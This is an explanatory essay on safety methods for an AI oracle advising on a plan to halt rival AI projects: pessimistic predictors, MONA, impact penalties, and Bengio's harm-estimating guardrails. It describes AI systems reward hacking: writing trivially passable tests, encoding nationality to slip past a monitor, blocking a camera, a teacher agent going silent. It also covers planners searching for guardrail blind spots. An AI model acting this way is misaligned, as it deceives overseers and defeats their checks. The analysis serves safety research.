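More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run, so they also looked for the effect in a real language model.

They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. It earned reward when the student, played by the language model Mixtral, replied with positive sentiment, and it could drift only a fixed amount from what Mixtral would write as the teacher. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then often gave an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Because silence is a simple pattern, starting it used much of the allowed drift and continuing it used almost none. Another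 language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 85% of the time under the smaller of two drift limits and 89% under the larger.

The experiment shows that a system can stay close to a prediction of human behavior and still do something that hardly any human would do, although a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't test part of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons other than being the best strategy.

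This matters for quantilization because the bound then applies to the predicted humans, not the real ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that real people would propose a certain catastrophic plan once in a trillion times, but the predictor assigns it a probability of one in a million. With q at one in a thousand, the operators think the risk from this plan is at most one in a billion, when the actual limit is one in a thousand.

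Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three models put the chance of an action at 20%, 15% and zero, the pessimistic predictor uses zero. The probabilities of all possible actions may then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, a system that stays close to this predictor is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real person.

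They don't know how to build a practical version, and they expect the method to allow only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Such performance could still be valuable in ordinary research. But in a plan to stop rival projects, the plausible models would disagree most about steps nobody has taken before, so the operators would get requests for help at the points where they most needed the oracle.

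### Planning for the worst plausible world

A system can be cautious about the world as well as about people. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers several explanations of how the world works and judges each course of action by its worst result under any of them. It considers only the most probable explanations, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability exceeds a set threshold β.

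Suppose an oracle compares two plans under three explanations, with invented chances of a good result.

| Explanation | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals give in under pressure | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Rivals negotiate | 30% | 90% | 55% |
| Rivals retaliate | 10% | 0% | 50% |

On average, plan A does better, with an 84% chance of a good result against 57.5% for plan B. An agent with β = 85% considers only the first two explanations and chooses A. An agent with β = 95% must also consider the third, so it chooses B, which has at worst a 50% chance of a good result, compared with zero for A.

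The agent also has a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor when it thinks the mentor might do much better, and it always asks when every option has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks falls towards zero.

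They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. For any such event, such as the release of a new virus, there is a description of the world that matches the true one exactly until the virus gets out, after which all reward is zero forever. Since nobody has released the virus yet, every observation fits both descriptions equally well, and no evidence can make the bad one less plausible compared with the true one. If β is high enough, the agent has to take the bad description into account, so the worst-case reward for releasing the virus is zero.

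The probability that the agent respects the precedent in this way is at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true description, and c is how plausible the bad description is compared with the true one. With invented values of w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, β = 99.99% gives a guarantee of at least 90%, whereas β = 99% gives none.

Designers don't have to define "catastrophe" for this to work, which is an advantage, but the theorem also covers unprecedented good events. Nobody has ever stopped every AI project in the world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to do it. It would leave the decision to its mentor, and the operators would again have to rely on their own plan.

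They could lower β until the agent no longer considers the bad description of stopping the rivals. But the agent may then also ignore warnings about real catastrophes, especially ones that are just as improbable or take longer to describe.

A pessimistic agent may still be very capable within familiar kinds of action. Cohen and Hutter tentatively suggest that people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those people have seen. An agent with β = 99% should be able to exploit most such patterns. For example, it might notice that certain shipping records reveal smuggled chips and recommend an ordinary customs inspection. That would help people enforce an agreement on AI once one had been reached.

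The method requires too much computation except for very simple sets of explanations, and it assumes that the true description is in the set. A cruder form of pessimism is practical for language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to a system that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones, because the scoring model may have overrated them, having seen few like them. An original plan would also look atypical, so the penalty would lower its score too.

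### Steps that an overseer finds promising

The operators could also allow new steps but require that a person can understand the purpose of each one in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on this idea, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to high total reward, including rewards that arrive much later. It can therefore learn a strategy whose early steps make sense only because of what happens afterwards, even if no human understands the connection. MONA trains each step only on

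immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn to follow long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings where ordinary training teaches a system to cheat over several steps.

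| Task | How the system cheats after ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | It writes tests that are correct but trivially easy to pass |
| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide on the loan | It hides the nationality in the summary in a coded form that a monitor misses |
| Push a block into a hole in front of a camera that counts blocks | It blocks the camera's view, then scores twice |

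The first two tasks used a language model with two steps per attempt, and the third used a simple grid with longer sequences. MONA prevented the cheating in all three without anyone having to detect it. In the programming task, the MONA system scored lower than the ordinary one on the training reward but did much better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. Better approval led to better behaviour, and even noisy approval could work well. But when approval depended on actual outcomes, the cheating could return.

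The results suggest that when an oracle advises on a long campaign, its trainers should reward each piece of advice for how promising it looks to careful people. They should never reward it for whether a campaign eventually succeeded, even in a simulation. An oracle trained this way would have no incentive to give advice today that sets a trap for next year.

The protection doesn't cover a complete plan delivered in one answer. Under MONA, such a plan is a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't prevent cheating within one step. A system can still gain by convincing the approver that a bad step is good. The operators would benefit only if they took advice one step at a time and could judge each step, which may not be possible for a plan of this kind.

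MONA gives up excellent strategies that look bad or pointless in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Similarly, a chess engine trained with MONA on a beginner's approval would not enable that beginner to outplay the world champion. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose potential for harm they consider limited.

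Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) prefers this kind of restriction to making a system optimise less strongly in general, because it expects weaker optimisation to hurt performance too much to be worthwhile. Short-sighted training, by contrast, need not make a system worse at short tasks. A company that sells AI services needs good performance every day, but operators who need only one plan might accept a much larger loss of performance, as long as the plan still works.

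Whether MONA could produce a plan that matters depends largely on Christiano's claim that recognising good ideas is much easier than having them. Alex, who could recognise good moves in deception chess, might have done well with an adviser trained with MONA. Overseers can also put far more effort into approval than Alex could, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets, tournaments or even whole research projects. An oracle might then recommend steps somewhat better than any person would think of, such as a cheaper way to verify what a data centre is running. But if stopping the rivals requires a step whose value no careful overseer can see, MONA training would not reward the oracle for suggesting it.

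### Penalties for side effects

Many harms come from unwanted effects that nobody mentioned. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, includes one in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable, but the reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up. Standard agents learned to take the quickest route.

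One remedy is to penalise an agent for changing things. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* introduces a method called attainable utility preservation, which chooses the action a with the highest

R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

R(a) is the reward for the action. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal after taking the action, or after doing nothing, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. A robot that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that requires the vase, while a robot that takes over a power station can do much more than before. Both changes lower the robot's score. The method made agents more careful in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live and die by simple rules.

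Such penalties work best for tasks with a small intended effect, like fetching a cup without breaking anything. The intended effect here, stopping every rival AI project, is enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the rivals counts as 100 units of change however it is done. A careful plan adds 5 units of side effects and has an 80% chance of success, while a ruthless plan adds 20 units and has a 95% chance. Each plan's score is its chance of success minus λ times the total change, and doing nothing scores zero.

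The careful plan beats the ruthless one only if λ is above 0.01, so that the penalty for the ruthless plan's extra 15 units outweighs its extra 15 percentage points of success. But the careful plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.8 ÷ 105, or about 0.0076. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so the oracle recommends the ruthless plan if the penalty is weak and doing nothing if it is strong.

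The operators could exempt the intended change, so that only the 5 and 20 units count. Any λ between 0.01 and 0.16 then gives the careful plan. MIRI's announcement mentions a similar idea of Taylor's, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the AI must keep its impact low only in a specified domain.

To grant such an exemption, somebody has to say exactly which effects count as intended. If a plan destroys every advanced chip, hospitals and weather services lose computers too. The operators might count this as a side effect, but it follows directly from what they asked for. Removing everyone else's ability to build AI also leaves whoever carried out the plan with much more power than anyone else. An exemption that covers this gain in power removes the penalty where it may matter most.

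Comparing a plan with doing nothing is also a problem if some rival would otherwise destroy the world, because doing nothing then leads to a world without people, and every plan that saves them counts as a huge change. If the designers instead compared the plan's results with the present state of the world, the oracle would lose points even for ordinary changes that would have happened anyway, such as elections and new inventions, and it might look for ways to prevent them.

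These difficulties are smaller for smaller requests. A bank that wants to secure its software can describe the change fairly precisely and would want the oracle to change nothing else. Many such requests together could make the world harder for a dangerous AI to attack, but they would not stop the rival AI projects.

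## Estimating the probability of harm and setting a limit

A penalty for side effects counts every change against a plan, even harmless ones. Operators could instead ask a predictor how likely the plan is to cause a catastrophe if people follow it, and reject the plan if that probability exceeds a set limit. They wouldn't have to understand the plan, just as most airline passengers rely on the low failure rate of jet engines without understanding how they work.

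As Bengio argued in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), the predictor needs no goals to estimate harm, because the estimate is only a prediction. He compared the predictor to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even if the prisoner is.

This is probably the best reply to Yudkowsky's claim that humans can't check any pivotal plan, since a machine would do the checking. But passengers trust aircraft engines because of millions of past flights, and there is no similar record for plans to stop every AI project, because nobody has ever followed one.

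### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them.

The operators need a predictor that is calibrated and that also gives dangerous plans a higher probability of catastrophe than safe ones. If 1% of plans caused a catastrophe, for example, a predictor that gave every plan a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the operators couldn't use it to decide which plans to avoid.

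The predictor's calibration on rare disasters is as hard to measure as the share of human plans that end in catastrophe, because people would have to follow thousands of plans and record the outcomes. The operators can test the predictor on questions with known answers, but they need some other reason to trust it on plans like theirs.

### The worst theory that is still plausible

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for such a reason in probability theory. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the correct member may be in a small minority and barely affect the average. If it takes the highest estimate, the result can't be lower than the correct member's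 estimate.

Real theories don't all fit the evidence equally well, and there is nearly always some far-fetched theory in which a harmless action ends in disaster. The committee therefore has to exclude theories whose posterior probability is too low. As an example with invented numbers, suppose three world models are used to assess the same plan.

| World model | Posterior | Chance that the plan causes harm |
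|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

The average, weighted by the posteriors, is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0117,

or 1.17%. About three quarters of this comes from model C, although C is probably wrong. If the operators instead take the worst estimate among models with a posterior of at least 5%, they leave out C and get 2%. If they include every model with at least 1%, they get 90%.

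| Rule | Estimated risk | Verdict with a limit of 1.5% | Verdict with a limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 1.17% | Accept | Accept |
| Worst model with at least 5% | 2% | Reject | Accept |
| Worst model with at least 1% | 90% | Reject | Reject |

The plan and the evidence are the same in every row. With the 1% cut-off, a tiny change in the evidence that lowered C's posterior to 0.9% would reduce the estimated risk from 90% to 2%.

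Bengio and colleagues prove two main results about rules of this kind. The first assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process, and that the true theory is on a countable list of distinct theories and has a prior probability above zero. The true theory's posterior then approaches 100% as data accumulate. The operators multiply each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm and pick the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the operators pick C, whose estimate of harm is 90%.

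History isn't a series of independent draws, so the second result drops that condition. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 100%. But for any chosen δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never falls below δ times its starting value. The operators can therefore rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If

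α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list, and the worst estimate on the list is never below the true risk. In the example, α = 5% keeps A and B, and α = 1% keeps all three, which gives the same 2% and 90% as before.

This condition is hard to meet. For us to be 95% sure that the bound holds with α = 1%, the true theory would have to start with a probability above 20%. With α = 5%, it would have to start above 100%, which is impossible. If the true theory started at one in a million, which is generous for a complete description of the world, α would have to be below one in 20 million. The list could then include theories that predict disaster from almost anything. A cut-off of 5% might work well in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that it would.

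### A gambling machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each pull pays that average plus random noise. The player can see the features and has to infer the list, one of 1,024 possibilities, from the payouts. The game lasts 25 pulls unless a payout exceeds a threshold, in which case the machine explodes and the game ends.

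The researchers set the threshold at about the average payout of the best arm, so that the most profitable choice would often be the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate cases where a goal such as profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail checked every arm before each pull and blocked those whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit.

Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The rule from the first theorem was also extremely cautious.

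This is a modest result for the cautious rules, because the experiment strongly favoured them. The true theory was certain to be among the 1,024, and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly, but neither condition would hold in the real world.

The researchers also measured how often the second rule overestimated the risk, as a cautious rule should. With a large α, it did so more often than the theorem guarantees. But it usually underestimated the risk for arms that had a 50% chance of exploding, and most of its overestimates were for safer arms. A guardrail can therefore be cautious overall and still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous choices.

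Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull. A player who takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of at least one explosion. The operators should therefore set the limit for the whole plan, not for each step.

### What the 2026 theorem covers

The 2024 bounds assume access to the exact posterior, but a real predictor is a neural network that only approximates it. The network's errors might all happen to make some disaster more likely. Bengio's 2026 paper argues that consequence-invariant training is very unlikely to produce such a network.

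The paper adds a formal test to the informal rule that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The test replaces possible futures with equally likely ones and leaves the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the new futures exactly as it treated the originals.

The paper illustrates this with a point that moves one step left or right at a time, in a direction that published forecasts influence. The setup is symmetrical, so a predictor that gives a 60% chance of a step to the right at position 3 must give a 60% chance of a step to the left at −3. It can't steer the point towards position 5 from both places, because it would have to push right at both. It could still steer the point towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image. Bengio proves that the exact posterior always passes the test. He requires the training process to pass it too,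 but admits that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

The safety theorem concerns "dangerous" predictors, meaning those that would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even behind a guardrail, compared with never answering at all. It states that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with about the same training score. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000 (both numbers are invented), the chance that the trained network is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

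Bengio expects R to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. His example is a guardrail that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, with 100 risky messages each, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. He offers this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. He expects C to be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training favours the dangerous predictors.

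Both expectations are plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The theorem also requires a guardrail that would be safe if it used the exact posterior.

A more serious problem for the operators is that they need the guardrail to approve a plan only once, so a single accidental error could lead to disaster. By the same rough calculation, the chance that a predictor makes one particular error is 1%, not 10^−20,000. The theorem leaves out accidental, uncoordinated errors and covers harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that an AI that wanted to get rid of humanity would need many coordinated actions over a long period. But the search has already built that coordination into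 a complete plan, and people then carry out the actions.

### Giving "harm" a meaning

The predictor needs a description of harm to estimate its probability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that nobody can write that description as a formula when the subject involves people and societies. He would write it in ordinary language and let the predictor spread its probability over different readings. If a plan is harmful on one plausible reading and harmless on another, the estimate will be well above zero and the guardrail will probably reject it.

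Suppose a plan would close every advanced chip factory for ten years, and the operators have asked the predictor for the probability of "severe damage to society". If the predictor gives a 40% chance (again an invented figure) that this phrase covers the closures, the estimated probability of harm is at least 40%. The plan then exceeds the limit even if everyone agrees about what it would do.

This caution works only if some reading of the description includes the harm. If the operators ask about deaths, a plan that leaves everybody alive under a permanent dictatorship can get a very low estimate on every reading. Bengio writes that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. He thinks an imperfect definition is acceptable because it is used only in the guardrail, not as a training goal. But operators who search thousands of plans for one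 that passes the guardrail are optimising against the definition, and they will tend to find plans whose harms it leaves out.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem with the data on past harm. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when somebody records it, and both fit the evidence equally well as long as the records are right. If a record is ever wrong, the evidence will favour the theory that predicts the records, since the data come from them. A plan that deceives the inspectors could then look harmless, much like the theft hidden from the cameras in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

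Their solution is to set the cut-off low enough to keep both theories on the list. If the description of harm includes tampering with records, the theory about real harm will assign a high probability of harm to the first plan that involves tampering, and the guardrail can reject it. But a low cut-off also keeps many far-fetched theories, which will cause the guardrail to reject many good plans.

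### Plans unlike anything in the data

A predictor with an excellent record on elections, medical trials and engineering projects could still be badly wrong about a plan that nobody has tried, and its overall record would hardly show this. If one test question in 10,000 concerned something unprecedented, and the predictor were completely wrong about all of those questions, its average error would rise by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

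Bengio's accuracy argument assumes that future events have the same causes as past events, which is reasonable for the laws of physics. But the data must also be enough to predict what those causes do in the new situation, and he says his theorems don't settle whether they are enough to recognise every relevant hazard. The theorems' guarantee is about agreement with the posterior, which can itself be wrong. For example, an honest predictor trained on everything people knew in 1930 might have given chlorofluorocarbons a very low chance of damaging the ozone layer.

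Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor can give a confidence interval around each probability, which shows how far to trust the answer, and that the system can reject questions whose answers are unreliable. Suppose the limit is 1% and the predictor estimates a plan's risk at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 4%. The estimate is below the limit, but the true risk could easily be above it, so a conservative guardrail would reject the plan.

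Confidence intervals would protect the operators from many bad estimates, including most of those caused by an obvious lack of data. But the intervals come from the same training as the estimates, so they may also be wrong, especially about a danger nobody has thought of.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio assumes that, with enough computation, the predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it. He proves that it will then rarely be very confident when the posterior isn't. For example, it would rarely put a risk below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. He notes that at any point in training there may still be unusual questions on which the predictor is overconfident. This may not matter much for ordinary users, who seldom ask such questions. But the operators' question is unusual by its nature, and a search may find more such questions.

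### Searching for the guardrail's mistakes

Suppose that the guardrail wrongly approves only 0.1% of dangerous plans. If the operators test one dangerous plan, the chance that it passes is one in a thousand. If they test 1,000 dangerous plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 10,000 such plans is about 99.995%. If all the plans relied on the same idea, the guardrail might approve all of them or none, and the chance that any passed could stay as low as 0.1%. The danger therefore depends on how varied the plans are, and they will be very varied in a search for something nobody has thought of.

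A neural network's estimate of the probability of harm includes the network's own error, so picking the plan with the lowest estimate favours plans whose estimates are too low, just as picking by human ratings favours overrated plans. An exact posterior wouldn't have this problem if it started from the right prior probabilities. If it gave a plan a 0.1% chance of harm, that figure would remain correct however many other plans people had compared, because it would already take all the evidence into account.

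A planner can also do better than random trial and error by using earlier rejections to look for the guardrail's blind spots. Bengio acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that a clever planner trained separately from the guardrail could find proposals that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect.

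LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the design as a generator of ideas with a neutral estimator that checks them. Bengio wants to train the two together as a single network. As the planner, the network would work out which action would achieve the user's goal, and as the guardrail, it would estimate the probability of harm. Because the designers control both parts, they can keep the planner from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. Training would then not push the planner to exploit the guardrail's errors.

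This is a good answer to the problem of a planner that learns to cheat, but a less complete one for the operators. It works only if the guardrail is uncertain where it is wrong. If the guardrail is confident in a mistake, the planner has no reason to avoid plans that exploit it. The operators can also select for such mistakes themselves, by asking for 10,000 plans and keeping the one that looks safest and most effective. If the plans come from people or from another company's model, nobody has trained the planner together with the guardrail. Bengio said in May that he had begun to work on the planner more recently. His 2026 paper leaves the design of such an agent for later, so its guarantee applies only to the predictor.

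The operators can partly protect themselves by testing very few plans. If they test only ten dangerous ones, the chance that any passes is about 1%. But a search that tries only a few plans may not find one that works, which is the same trade-off they faced when they decided how strong an answer to request.

### When the limit rejects every strong plan

Bengio thinks society should choose the limit, and that it may accept different levels of risk for different kinds of harm. He told 80,000 Hours that he personally finds even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" with AI unacceptable.

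A plan for stopping every rival project would have great difficulty meeting that standard. It would affect governments and armies in many countries, so it is easy to imagine plausible models in which one of them retaliates. If the operators use the worst model with a posterior of at least 1%, one such model that predicts a war is enough to reject the plan. The same problem appeared on a small scale with the exploding machine, where the most cautious guardrails prevented explosions mainly by blocking nearly every arm.

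Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help, as in the work on pessimistic agents. But no mentor can demonstrate how to stop every AI project safely.

The definition of harm can also rule out a pivotal act that goes entirely as planned. One of the harmful events in Bengio's 2026 paper is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond some threshold. A group that stops everyone else from building advanced AI has almost certainly crossed any such threshold. Exempting the operators would have the same drawback as exempting their gain in power from a penalty for side effects.

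Bengio would probably not count such a rejection as a failure, because he wants rivals to be restrained by agreement. In the interview he outlined a simple treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, not use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. To him, a guardrail that blocks every plan for overpowering the rest of the world may be working correctly. Someone who expects no treaty in time will object that it leaves the rival projects running.

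### Comparing the plan with doing nothing

A fixed limit takes no account of what happens if the operators refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, it has an 80% chance of stopping the rivals. If nobody stops them, they have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe themselves. The total risk if people follow the plan is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.107,

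or about 11%, compared with 30% if they do nothing. A limit of 1% would reject a plan that cuts the danger by almost two thirds.

The comparison depends heavily on the rivals' chance of causing a catastrophe, which is as hard to estimate as the first probability. If that chance were 3% instead of 30%, following the plan would raise the total risk from 3% to about 5.6%. The plan reduces the risk only if the rivals' chance is above about 6.2%, and informed people's estimates of it differ by far more than this.

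The precautionary principle applies both to following the plan and to doing nothing. Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that people should apply the principle when a harm is extreme and its probability unknown. He gave the example of geoengineering, which people avoid because current climate models aren't good enough to show that it would do more good than harm. A plan for stopping every rival looks a lot like geoengineering, since it intervenes in the whole world based on untested predictions. But Bengio was arguing against the race to build powerful AI, which doing nothing would allow to continue.

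The same difficulty arises with the three world models. Suppose that "harm" now means a catastrophe from any cause, and that its probability if people do nothing is 10%, 40% and 90% under models A, B and C. The average risk of doing nothing is 13.5%, far above the plan's 1.17%. But if the operators use the highest estimate from any model with a posterior of at least 1%, they get 90% for both the plan and inaction, so the rule that rejects the plan gives them no reason to prefer inaction.

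The guardrail in Bengio's 2026 paper compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set limit or more, and it counts a decrease as zero. If "harm" includes a catastrophe caused by rivals, a plan that lowers the total risk will pass. If it includes only harm that the plan causes, the comparison leaves out the risk from rivals. The definition of harm therefore determines which policy the operators are using. Bengio assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and he says that cases where withholding carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

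A limit on log-odds allows more additional risk when the world is already more dangerous. With a limit of 0.1, an answer can raise a risk of 1% to about 1.1%, but a risk of 30% to about 32%. Small increases can also add up. If 40 steps each raised the log-odds by just under 0.1, and the increases added together, a risk of 1% would grow to nearly 36%. Bengio recognises that individually acceptable answers could combine into something worse, and he requires designers to check the whole sequence or to assume that it is safe.

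Comparing a plan with inaction also makes it easier to justify a reckless plan, because a group that already wants to act can raise its estimate of the danger from rivals. If five groups each have a plan that would make things worse, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that inaction is riskier, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A fixed limit is harder to rationalize ignoring, especially if people set it before they see the plan.

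Besides following the plan now or doing nothing, the operators can usually wait, ask for something smaller, or show their evidence to governments. Suppose that waiting a year carries a 3% risk of catastrophe, and that further checks during that year would reduce the plan's own risk from 5% to 1%. The total risk of waiting and then acting is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%, slightly lower than the 5% risk of acting now. If waiting a year carried a 10% risk, acting now would be better. To make this comparison, the operators need to know how soon their rivals will become dangerous, which the predictor's estimate for the plan doesn't include.
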